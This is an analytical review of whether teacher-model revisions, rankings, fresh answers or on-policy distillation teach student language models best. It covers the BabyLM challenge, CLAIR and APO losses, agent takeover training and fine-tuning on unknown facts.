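BabyLM's tests could also miss some benefits of revisions. BLiMP measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability to, whereas revisions correct the student's own writing. Charpentier and colleagues don't report the quality of the revision baseline's writing, which could have improved without affecting its benchmark scores.

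### The 2026 challenge

In 2025, four teams entered ten models in the interaction track. Choshen and colleagues explain that the organisers merged it into the main English tracks in 2026 because it had too few entries and none of them outperformed the models in the Strict track, where students learn from up to 100 million words.

The overall scores only partly support the second reason. The storytelling model scored 37.6, higher than both Strict winners (36.6 and 35.5). It scored lower than BLaLM (39.0), a Strict model from a workshop paper, and well below the GPT-BERT baselines.

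The organisers kept the SimPO model as a baseline, but as of early December they don't appear to have published a new score for it or the findings of the 2026 challenge.

Entrants' papers give some of the other results. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that plain GPT-2 had an overall score of 37.38 on the 10-million-word track in July. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes two entries on that track, which scored 38.16 and 37.91 and ranked 53rd and 60th of 127. The quarter-point gap between those two entries spans seven places, so a lead of about one point is hardly decisive.

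The 2026 scores won't be directly comparable with those from 2025 because the organisers changed the tests. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists only reading and age of acquisition under human-likeness, without the wug tests that produced most of the revision baseline's gain. Averaging only those two measures in the 2025 results shrinks the baseline's human-likeness lead over plain GPT-2 from 3.3 points to about 1.4.

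Padovani and colleagues found that the 2025 program calculated the age-of-acquisition score for their models from only one to five words, because it rejected the learning curves of all the others. The models' scores were either zero or close to −80.

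## Do revisions teach more than fresh answers, rankings or token probabilities?

In what appears to be the only direct comparison, a student model learned more from revisions than from rankings or fresh answers, but only when trained with a loss designed for revisions. The advantage over rankings was small, and fresh answers worked better than revisions when the student was simply trained to imitate them. Nobody appears to have compared revisions with the teacher's token probabilities.

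### The CLAIR experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, or CLAIR. Their student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and their teacher was GPT-4 Turbo. They built four sets of preference pairs from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **Revisions:** The teacher's revision of the student's answer is the preferred text and the original is the rejected one.
- **On-policy rankings:** The student writes two answers and the teacher picks the better one.
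- **Off-policy rankings:** Both answers come from other models, and an existing dataset supplies the ranking. Models weaker than the student wrote about 80% of the preferred answers.
- **Fresh answers:** The teacher answers without seeing the student's attempt. Its answer is the preferred text and the student's is the rejected one.

Revisions could beat rankings simply because a stronger model wrote the preferred text. Fresh answers control for this because the stronger model writes them too.

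The researchers told the teacher to "minimally improve a student's answer" and to copy every part that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs.

Even so, the revisions changed a lot of the text. On average, they were only slightly closer to the student's original answer than a second attempt by the student would have been. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of tokens that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The average was 43% for revisions, 39% for two separate answers by the student and 24% for fresh answers.

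### A loss that treats the two texts separately

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also proposed a family of losses called Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). Let $r(y) = \beta\Delta(y)$ be the change in a text's log-probability since the reference copy was frozen, scaled by $\beta$. The variant called APO-zero is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r(y_w)) + \sigma(r(y_l))$$

Like DPO, APO-zero raises the preferred text's probability and lowers the rejected text's. DPO gives both texts the same weight, $\sigma(r(y_l) - r(y_w))$, which shrinks as $r(y_w)$ rises relative to $r(y_l)$. APO-zero gives each text its own weight, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is largest when that text's probability has not changed and shrinks as the probability moves in either direction.

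Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the student's original text has lost 60 nats and the revision has lost 5. The weights are then:

| Loss | Upward push on the revision | Downward push on the original |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| APO-zero | 0.235 | 0.002 |

DPO has almost stopped training on this pair, although the revision is less probable than at the start. APO-zero has stopped lowering the original's probability but still raises the revision's, so it can reverse some likelihood displacement. It can't guarantee that displacement won't happen, because at the start of training it pushes the revision up and the original down equally, as DPO does.

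Another variant, APO-down, lowers the probability of both texts but lowers that of the rejected text more. It suits pairs in which even the preferred text is worse than what the student usually writes.

### What the student learned from each dataset

The researchers trained the student for 18 epochs with each combination of dataset and loss, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They tested the checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. On the June 2024 version, the student scored 41.45% before training, about 17 points behind its teacher. The best checkpoint from each run changed that score by the following number of points:

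| Training data | Imitation | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| On-policy rankings | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Off-policy rankings | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Fresh answers | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

For imitation, the student trained only on the preferred texts.

Revisions closed 45% of the gap between student and teacher with APO-zero, but hardly helped with DPO or imitation. Fresh answers helped when the student imitated them, but made the student worse under all three preference losses in the table. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between a fresh answer and the student's.

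### How reliable is the lead over rankings?

The 7.65 figure is the best of 18 checkpoint results, and the researchers chose that checkpoint using the same test, so the figure can reflect luck as well as learning. Averaging over all 18 checkpoints avoids this problem. The average was +2.93 for revisions with APO-zero and +1.60 for on-policy rankings with their best loss, APO-down. On the August version of the benchmark, which has different questions, the averages were +4.39 and +3.06. Revisions led by about 1.3 points both times, which is more convincing evidence than the 7.65 figure but a much smaller advantage than that figure suggests.

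The best checkpoints also scored closer together in August, at +5.95 for revisions and +5.35 for rankings. A version of APO-zero that treats the texts in a pair as separate examples raised the figure for rankings to +5.60. The June benchmark has 988 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The gain was also uneven. Just over half of it came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions on which the student's accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, the second-largest part of the benchmark, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

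Rankings did best on AlpacaEval 2, raising the student's length-corrected win rate by 7.63 points with APO-down, compared with 5.08 for revisions with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers, and they doubt that the length correction works for models that always write long answers. A flawed correction could explain why imitating fresh answers gained 6.99 points, since that student's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. It doesn't explain the result for rankings, which lengthened answers by 386 characters, less than the 520 for revisions.

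The result for imitating revisions is also doubtful because the paper prints the same June figures, including the average and standard deviation, for imitating revisions and imitating top-ranked answers. The two methods' August figures differ, so one of the June entries may be a copying error.

The results also don't show how SimPO would perform, because the researchers didn't try it. After training, the student still assigned a higher probability to the original texts than to the revisions in pairs it hadn't trained on, although the gap had narrowed. SimPO would still give such pairs a large weight. The BabyLM student also imitates each revision before any preference training, a step that the CLAIR runs didn't include.

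### Later evidence on small contrasts

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison in 2025 or 2026, though developers have adopted parts of the method. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using CLAIR to refine the preferred answers in the LFM2 models' instruction-following data, combined with length-normalised losses, the family that includes SimPO. The full preference dataset had about 700,000 conversations, so the method is practical at scale, but this doesn't show that revisions were better than the alternatives.

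Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, used APO-zero for its small model SmolLM3. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), reports a gain of 15 to 20 points on instruction-following tests over the model before preference training. This comparison doesn't show whether DPO would have done as well.

Other studies test the idea behind CLAIR, that the two texts in a pair should differ in little besides quality. *DCRM* did so with pairs that were not revisions. It trained Llama-3.2-1B on answers from two other models, always labelling the stronger model's answer as preferred, and the student's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model instead ranked the student's own answers, the win rate rose to 22.8%. The stronger model used more emojis, and the student picked up stylistic habits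 of this kind. Across many datasets, the paper's measure of pair quality correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59.

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) made pairs of slightly different texts by adding errors to correct text. They first trained their student, Falcon2-11B, to imitate worked solutions to the GSM8K school mathematics problems one step at a time. They then trained it with DPO, using the correct next step as the preferred text.

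They produced the rejected steps in two ways. In the first, they replaced every digit in the correct step with a random one and left the surrounding words unchanged, so "12 + 5 = 17" might become "48 + 1 = 90". In the second, they had a model write the next step. Since that step might be correct, they replaced its digits too.

| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 55.4% |
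| Correct steps with random digits | 58.9% |
| Llama-7B's steps with random digits | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2B's steps with random digits | 53.7% |
| A DPO-trained Falcon2-11B's steps with random digits | 55.7% |

All the rejected steps contain random digits, so they differ mainly in whether their wording matches that of the correct step. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of small contrasts, and the steps with matching wording did best. Their lead of 2.8 points over Llama-7B's steps is modest for a test of 1,319 questions, but it grew to 4.8 points with three rejected steps for every correct one, as accuracy rose to 59.3% for the corrupted correct steps and fell to 54.5% for Llama-7B's. Llama-7B's steps did slightly better on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

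PORT doesn't show that revisions would work equally well, because its random digits are mistakes the student might never make, whereas a revision corrects a mistake the student did make.

*VaPR* (2025) reports a similar benefit for models that process images and text. The researchers paired good answers with generated flawed ones that matched them in style and length. Models trained on these pairs scored 4 to 6% higher on average than models trained on two other preference datasets.

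Two more studies disagree about whether the contrast between the preferred and rejected text matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the result depends mainly on the quality of the preferred text and less on the rejected text. If so, fresh answers from a strong teacher should work at least as well as revisions.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports the opposite view. Its preference pairs came from two weak Qwen 2.5 models, with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers preferred to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a larger model, on these pairs with SimPO raised its average score across 11 measures from 57.2 to 62.4, and DPO raised it about one point more. The student had little to gain from imitating the 3-billion-parameter model, so it probably learned mostly from the difference between the two answers. The result also shows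 that SimPO can work with pairs labelled only by their source, as BabyLM's are.

### Is imitating a strong teacher enough?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether rankings from a strong model add anything beyond that model's own answers. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the usual answers.

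Their ranking procedure had two stages. The student first imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answer with the student's, and the student trained on these pairs with DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval could exceed that of a student that only imitated GPT-3.5 by more than ten points, though Llama 7B improved much less.

But students that imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better, whichever base model they started from. The same was true when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the rankings, the ranking stage added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback had looked effective largely because a strong model's rankings made up for a weak model's answers. Their test should have favoured rankings, since the model that ranked the training pairs also judged the results.

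A simulation with 100 possible answers illustrates one possible reason. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Training the student on rankings of pairs of its own answers improves it, but it still does worse than a student trained to imitate the teacher, because it rarely produces a very good answer for the ranking to reward.

Revisions avoid this limit because the teacher writes the preferred text. But a light revision keeps much of the student's weaker writing, which makes it a poorer target for imitation than a fresh answer. The CLAIR results are consistent with this. Imitating fresh answers gained 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August, while imitating revisions gained 0.65 and 2.70. Fresh answers may therefore be better for imitation, and revisions better for preference pairs.

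Later work suggests that preference training can still help after imitation. In *SODA*, the student first imitates fresh answers from GPT-5-Chat. It then trains with DPO on pairs in which those answers are preferred to its own. *SODA* samples the student's answers only once, before any training.

They tested four students with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers on a scale where 50 means as good as its own. The students averaged 46.9 before training, 47.8 after imitation and 50.1 after DPO. The first two figures come from an earlier paper, so the runs may not match exactly.

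This seems to contradict the CLAIR experiment, where DPO on fresh answers lowered the MixEval-Hard score by 5 points. It also lowered the CLAIR student's score by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, so the contradiction may not be explained by AI judges rewarding style that doesn't count on a test with known answers. A more likely explanation is that SODA's students imitated the teacher first, so the preferred answers were already fairly probable when DPO began.

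SODA also shows that it helps to take the rejected text from the student. With Qwen2.5-3B, the score on one set of prompts was 47.5 after imitation and 49.2 after the full procedure. When another small model's answers replaced the student's as the rejected texts, the score was 48.0, so about two-thirds of the gain from DPO depended on using the student's own text. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern.

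But more recent student text didn't help. When the researchers replaced the rejected answers with new samples after 200 training steps, these two students' scores fell to 47.8 and 47.4. The researchers argue that the improved students' answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. This result may not apply to BabyLM, where the teacher writes a new revision for each new completion.

### Scoring every token the student writes

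In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a completion and the teacher, without writing any text itself, supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. SODA traces the approach to work published in 2024, including MiniLLM by Gu and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues' paper on learning from self-generated mistakes.

MiniLLM minimises the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. At a position with preceding text $c$, it is

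$$\sum_{a \in V}\pi_\theta(a \mid c)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{q(a \mid c)}$$

where $q$ is again the teacher's distribution over the vocabulary $V$. Each term is weighted by the student's probability, so the largest penalties are for tokens that the student likes and the teacher doesn't. Suppose the two models give these probabilities after "the dogs":

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the divergence |
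|---|---|---|---|
| "was" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| "had" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| "were" | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.22 |

The student can tell that "was" is a serious mistake and that it uses "had" slightly too often.

On-policy distillation never shows the student a corrected text. If the student writes "the dogs was", the teacher's next probabilities are for continuing that faulty phrase, and "barking" may get a high one. A revision changes "was" to "were" and continues from there.

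This difference matters more in long tasks. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies on-policy distillation to agents, which are models that act over many turns and observe the results. An early mistake changes what the agent sees later and can lead to situations where the teacher's probabilities are less reliable. The method therefore has the teacher intervene selectively instead of treating every turn alike.

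On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The Thinking Machines article cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who compared the two on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Both methods started from a score of 55.0%. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

The comparison behind these figures didn't include revisions. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, although researchers are trying to remove that requirement. Song and Zheng list OmniOPD, a 2026 method whose title calls it "logit-free", meaning it doesn't use the teacher's raw scores for each token.

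### When the teacher takes over partway

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix bugs by reading files, editing code and running tests. The student starts a task, and at a randomly chosen point within the first 30 turns, the teacher takes over and finishes it. The teacher isn't told that another model did the earlier work.

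The student then learns to imitate the teacher's turns, with its own earlier turns as context. Those earlier turns still contain the student's mistakes, which a revision would have corrected, so the examples show how to recover from them. The researchers train only on runs whose final code passes the tests.

The idea comes from DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. If the teacher continues to the end, tests can check the outcome.

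For their larger student, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, the teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, were:

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 runs with a takeover and 961 complete teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 runs with a takeover and 2,000 complete teacher runs | 40.0% |

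The last two rows suggest that takeovers and complete demonstrations teach partly different things. The lead over demonstrations alone is three or four points, and each score has a standard error of about two, so the evidence is moderate.

Two details of the procedure mattered as much as the takeover. The first was that the student did not train on its own turns. When it did, it solved only 31.8% of the problems, losing nearly the whole gain, though a smaller student with 7 billion parameters was unaffected. The second was a filter that removed runs in which an agent repeated the same action or kept reading files without making progress. It dropped only 3.6% of the larger student's runs, all of which had passed the tests, but without it the score fell to 36.4%.

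The first finding raises a question about BabyLM, where the student imitates the whole revision, including any of its own words that the teacher kept. But the BabyLM teacher could have changed those words, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' teacher had to accept the student's earlier turns.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues found in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) that explanations can add as much as corrections. Their student models handled airline and retail customer service and shopped in a simulated online store. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every action the student took and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one.

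Training on corrected actions alone raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points across four students and two environments. Keeping the mistake in the context and also training on the critique added another 8.4 points on average, or 5.6 if one very large gain is excluded. Students that learned to write only the critique did better than students that learned only the correction.

Part of the teacher's advantage came from seeing the reference solution and the scoring criteria. When it couldn't see them, the results of three smaller students fell by an average of 7.5 points. With them, Gemma 4 31B even improved by learning from critiques of its own actions.

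Imitating the teacher's complete runs, the equivalent of fresh answers, gave mixed results. In customer service, it beat critiques and corrections for two of the three smaller students. In the online store, success fell after this training to between 15 and 19%, because the students kept searching for products until they ran out of turns.

### Cost and access

The methods divide the work differently between the two models. For a single prompt, the costs are roughly as follows:

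| Method | The student writes | The teacher reads | The teacher writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating fresh answers | Nothing | The prompt | A full answer |
| SODA | One answer | The prompt | A full answer |
| On-policy rankings | Two answers | The prompt and both answers | A choice, sometimes after reasoning |
| Revisions | One answer | The prompt and the answer | A full answer, sometimes after reasoning |
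| On-policy distillation | New answers throughout training | The prompt and each answer | Nothing |
| Takeover for agents | The first turns | The task and the student's turns | The remaining turns |

Sharma and colleagues point out that a ranking can take more compute than a fresh answer, even though the output can be a single letter, because the model has to read two complete answers first. Revisions also take more compute than fresh answers, because the teacher has to read the original answer and then copy out the parts it doesn't change.

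On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher must be available throughout training because the student keeps producing new text. Developers can collect fresh answers before training starts. They can also collect revisions in advance if sampling the original student once is enough, but BabyLM's revisions require the teacher in every round.

Collecting the data in advance can save a lot of time. SODA took about four hours to train a 7-billion-parameter student on eight GPUs. An adversarial method that also learns only from the teacher's text took about 40 hours, because it samples new student answers at every step and trains a second model to distinguish them from the teacher's. SODA matched or beat the adversarial method's score in 15 of 16 comparisons.

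## What can a stronger model's revisions teach, and what can they not?

Revisions can teach a student the form of good text and help it use knowledge it already has. They teach new facts poorly, and how much reasoning skill they can teach depends heavily on the student.

One correction can combine several of these lessons. Suppose a student writes "The capital of Toledo District are Belmopan" and the teacher changes this to "The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda." Replacing "are" with "is" corrects the form. If the student sometimes answers "Punta Gorda" when asked, the new place name makes existing knowledge more reliable, but if it never does, the revision contains a new fact. A new skill would be a way of working out answers, such as checking a calculation before giving the result.

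Most of the relevant experiments trained students on complete answers instead of revisions, so they apply most directly to the stage where the student imitates the revision.

### Form

An early test came from Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. The students' answers soon looked like ChatGPT's:

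| Feature of the answer | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second answer by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's answer does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's answer does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Human evaluators rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter student and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter one. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, a student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did. The content was wrong, but evaluators without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

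Grammar is also a matter of form, and a revision shows exactly which words to change. But training on revisions doesn't always improve grammar. The BabyLM revision baseline did slightly worse than plain GPT-2 on grammar tests.

### Better use of what the student knows

Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered. This raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 17% to 22% for the smaller LLaMA and from 20% to 27% for the larger one, close to ChatGPT's 31%. The 6,000 answers could supply only a small part of the knowledge the test covers, so most of the gain probably came from learning to retrieve facts LLaMA had already stored and to state them briefly.

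Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, separated known from unknown facts directly. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Correct answers from the model | Example | Share of questions |
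|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer is always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer is sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

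They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category and tested all four copies on the same new questions:

| Training questions | Accuracy when stopped at the best point | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Training was most useful on facts that the model recalled only some of the time. It raised accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts that the model recalled reliably. The training questions didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have become better at retrieving what it had already learned.

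### New facts

Corrections probably contain more unknown facts than ordinary training text, because they occur where the student was wrong. Suppose PaLM 2-S gave its most probable answer to 100 of these questions and was wrong on half of the maybe-known ones. It would make about 64 mistakes, 36 of them on unknown facts, so these would make up 56% of the corrections but only 36% of the questions.

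Gekhman and colleagues found that the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and that learning them made it worse at answering other questions. A simple formula described the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. If the training set has equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and falls to 36.4% when it has learned everything. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of the harm.

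A common explanation is that this training rewards guessing. A student model that knows nothing about a place, such as Benedict, learns to name a county for it anyway, and may do the same for other places it doesn't know.

Later experiments point to interference with stored facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They then tested it on other facts that it had known before training:

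| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | About 93% or more | About 91% |

Attention layers carry information between token positions, and training only these layers let the model learn the question format without learning the new facts. *Self-distillation* adds a penalty when the student's token probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy, saved after one epoch of training on known facts. DPO is based on a similar penalty, which SimPO lacks.

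To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and about places labelled with random codes. Training on the facts with realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, and it forgot more as the number of new facts grew. The facts with random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. These results are evidence against a simple lack of storage space as the cause, and suggest that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

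Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a related effect using invented people. They first taught a model facts about these people, such as their universities and birth years. When every training example of one type of fact was new, the model's accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Its attention to the person's name when answering also fell. Adding some known facts late in training largely reversed both declines.

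The damage is smaller with ordinary instruction data, where only some examples contain facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples of this data, its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2%, and the model also followed instructions slightly better.

Another option is to remove claims that the student can't support. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, had GPT-5-mini split 3,468 human-written answers into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered each question twice. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answers without the claims that the student couldn't recall consistently, about a fifth of the factual ones. They compared this method, Recall Rewrite, with an existing filter called UNIT, which removes claims to which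 the student assigns a low probability. The test was to write biographies of 500 people:

| Training text | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| UNIT | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite made the student more reliable largely by making it refuse half of the requests. UNIT improved reliability less but lost almost no correct information, so it is preferable if the student should keep answering. A developer could apply either check to the claims that a teacher adds in a revision.

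All these studies used imitation. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that DPO could have similar effects but didn't test it. The results also apply less to BabyLM, whose student starts with no knowledge to lose.

### New reasoning skill

Imitation can improve reasoning a great deal if the student is large enough. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, one teacher wrote long solutions that reconsidered earlier steps, and another wrote short, direct ones. In a second comparison, the teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests for the Qwen2.5 students:

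| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, while larger ones learned more from long solutions. Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence that small students need small teachers is weaker. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored higher with the small teacher, but the difference is roughly equal to one question on AIME, the smallest test, where each question changes the average by about 0.7 points. Only the smallest students did clearly worse with the large teacher.

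A mixture of long and short solutions worked better than either alone. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones. Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the necessary background knowledge, because a small model already specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions.

The 32-billion-parameter student's result is much more encouraging than the 2023 results on imitating ChatGPT. But it is hard to tell whether the student acquired a new skill or learned to use one it already had. The tokens whose ranking changed most were words like "wait" and "But", which suggests that the student partly learned a style of working. That style may have led it to check steps that it was already able to check.

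Other studies disagree about how strong the teacher should be. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that making a teacher larger or training it longer could make the student worse when the teacher guided pretraining. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that when two teachers differed greatly in performance, the better one produced students that were at least as good. A recent study of on-policy distillation in mathematics may explain the disagreement. According to *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), that study found that distillation succeeded when the two models had compatible ways of thinking and the teacher had abilities that were new to the student.

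A revision could narrow the gap by keeping the student's approach and fixing one step. No study here compares revisions with complete solutions for small student models on reasoning tasks, so this advantage is still a guess.

### What a revision leaves out

Even a perfect revision doesn't include the reason for the change. If the teacher changes "The list of names are long" to "The list of names is long", the student should learn that the verb agrees with "list". It could instead learn that "is" follows "names", which would lead it to write "The names is long". It needs more examples to rule out the wrong pattern. The teacher could also state the rule in a critique, and adding critiques helped the agents that Zeng and colleagues trained.

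The student also has to make a mistake before the teacher can correct it. If the student always writes "It rained, so we stayed inside," its outputs never show that it can't form "If it hadn't rained, we would have gone out." Suppose it attempts such a sentence in one completion out of 1,000 and gets it wrong half the time, and the teacher corrects 80% of these mistakes. A BabyLM round of about 13,000 passages would then produce about five corrections. A developer who wanted to teach this construction would do better to write prompts that require it or add new examples of it.

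The teacher can correct only the mistakes it notices. If it overlooks one, that mistake stays in the revision and the student learns to imitate it.

### How much depends on the student?

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, June 2026) compared the student's influence with the teacher's. The study tested 13 models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, using every model as both student and teacher, for a total of 169 pairs. The student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and when an attempt failed, the teacher wrote feedback without revealing the answer. The researchers didn't train the models, so the study measures how well a student acts on feedback at the time, not what it retains.

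The student's identity explained roughly 77 to 97% of the variation in improvement, depending on the task, while the teacher's explained about 1 to 13%. For example, GPT-OSS-120B began ahead of Gemma4-31B on competition mathematics, but Gemma improved more and overtook it.

These percentages overstate how much depends on the student's ability to use feedback, because students also improved when they simply tried again. The table shows the average share of problems solved within ten attempts:

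| Task | No feedback | The student's own feedback | Feedback from its best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Visual puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Retrying produced about half as much gain as the best teacher. Retrying depends only on the student, so it increases the share of variation that the student explains. The best teacher was chosen from 13 after the results were known, so its results look slightly better than a developer could expect.

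For a given student, the solve rate was on average 9 to 16 percentage points higher with the best teacher than with the worst. The best teacher was often not the strongest problem solver. In roughly 30 to 40% of comparisons, depending on the task, the student did better with the teacher that solved fewer problems itself.

Some teachers were limited by what they could notice. When four Gemma models taught one another to solve the language puzzles, showing the teacher the correct answer raised the share of puzzles solved from 19.5% to 46.3%. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and programming.

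When the teacher revises a draft, the student doesn't have to make the correction itself, but it still has to learn from it. A developer could therefore test several teachers on a small sample of the student's drafts before choosing one. After training, the developer could compare the student with another student that received the same amount of training without revisions.

### Can a student surpass the text it learns from?

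A student usually gets worse when it imitates text worse than its own, but it can improve by learning the difference between two bad texts if one is better than the other. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* calls this *delta learning*.

Its clearest example uses Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter student, and answers from two smaller Llama models. These are the scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

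| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tülu before training | 76.0% |
| Llama with 3 billion parameters | 75.7% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters | 44.4% |
| Tülu after imitating the 3B model | 70.3% |
| Tülu after imitating the 1B model | 46.4% |
| Tülu after DPO, with the 3B model's answers preferred to the 1B model's | 81.5% |

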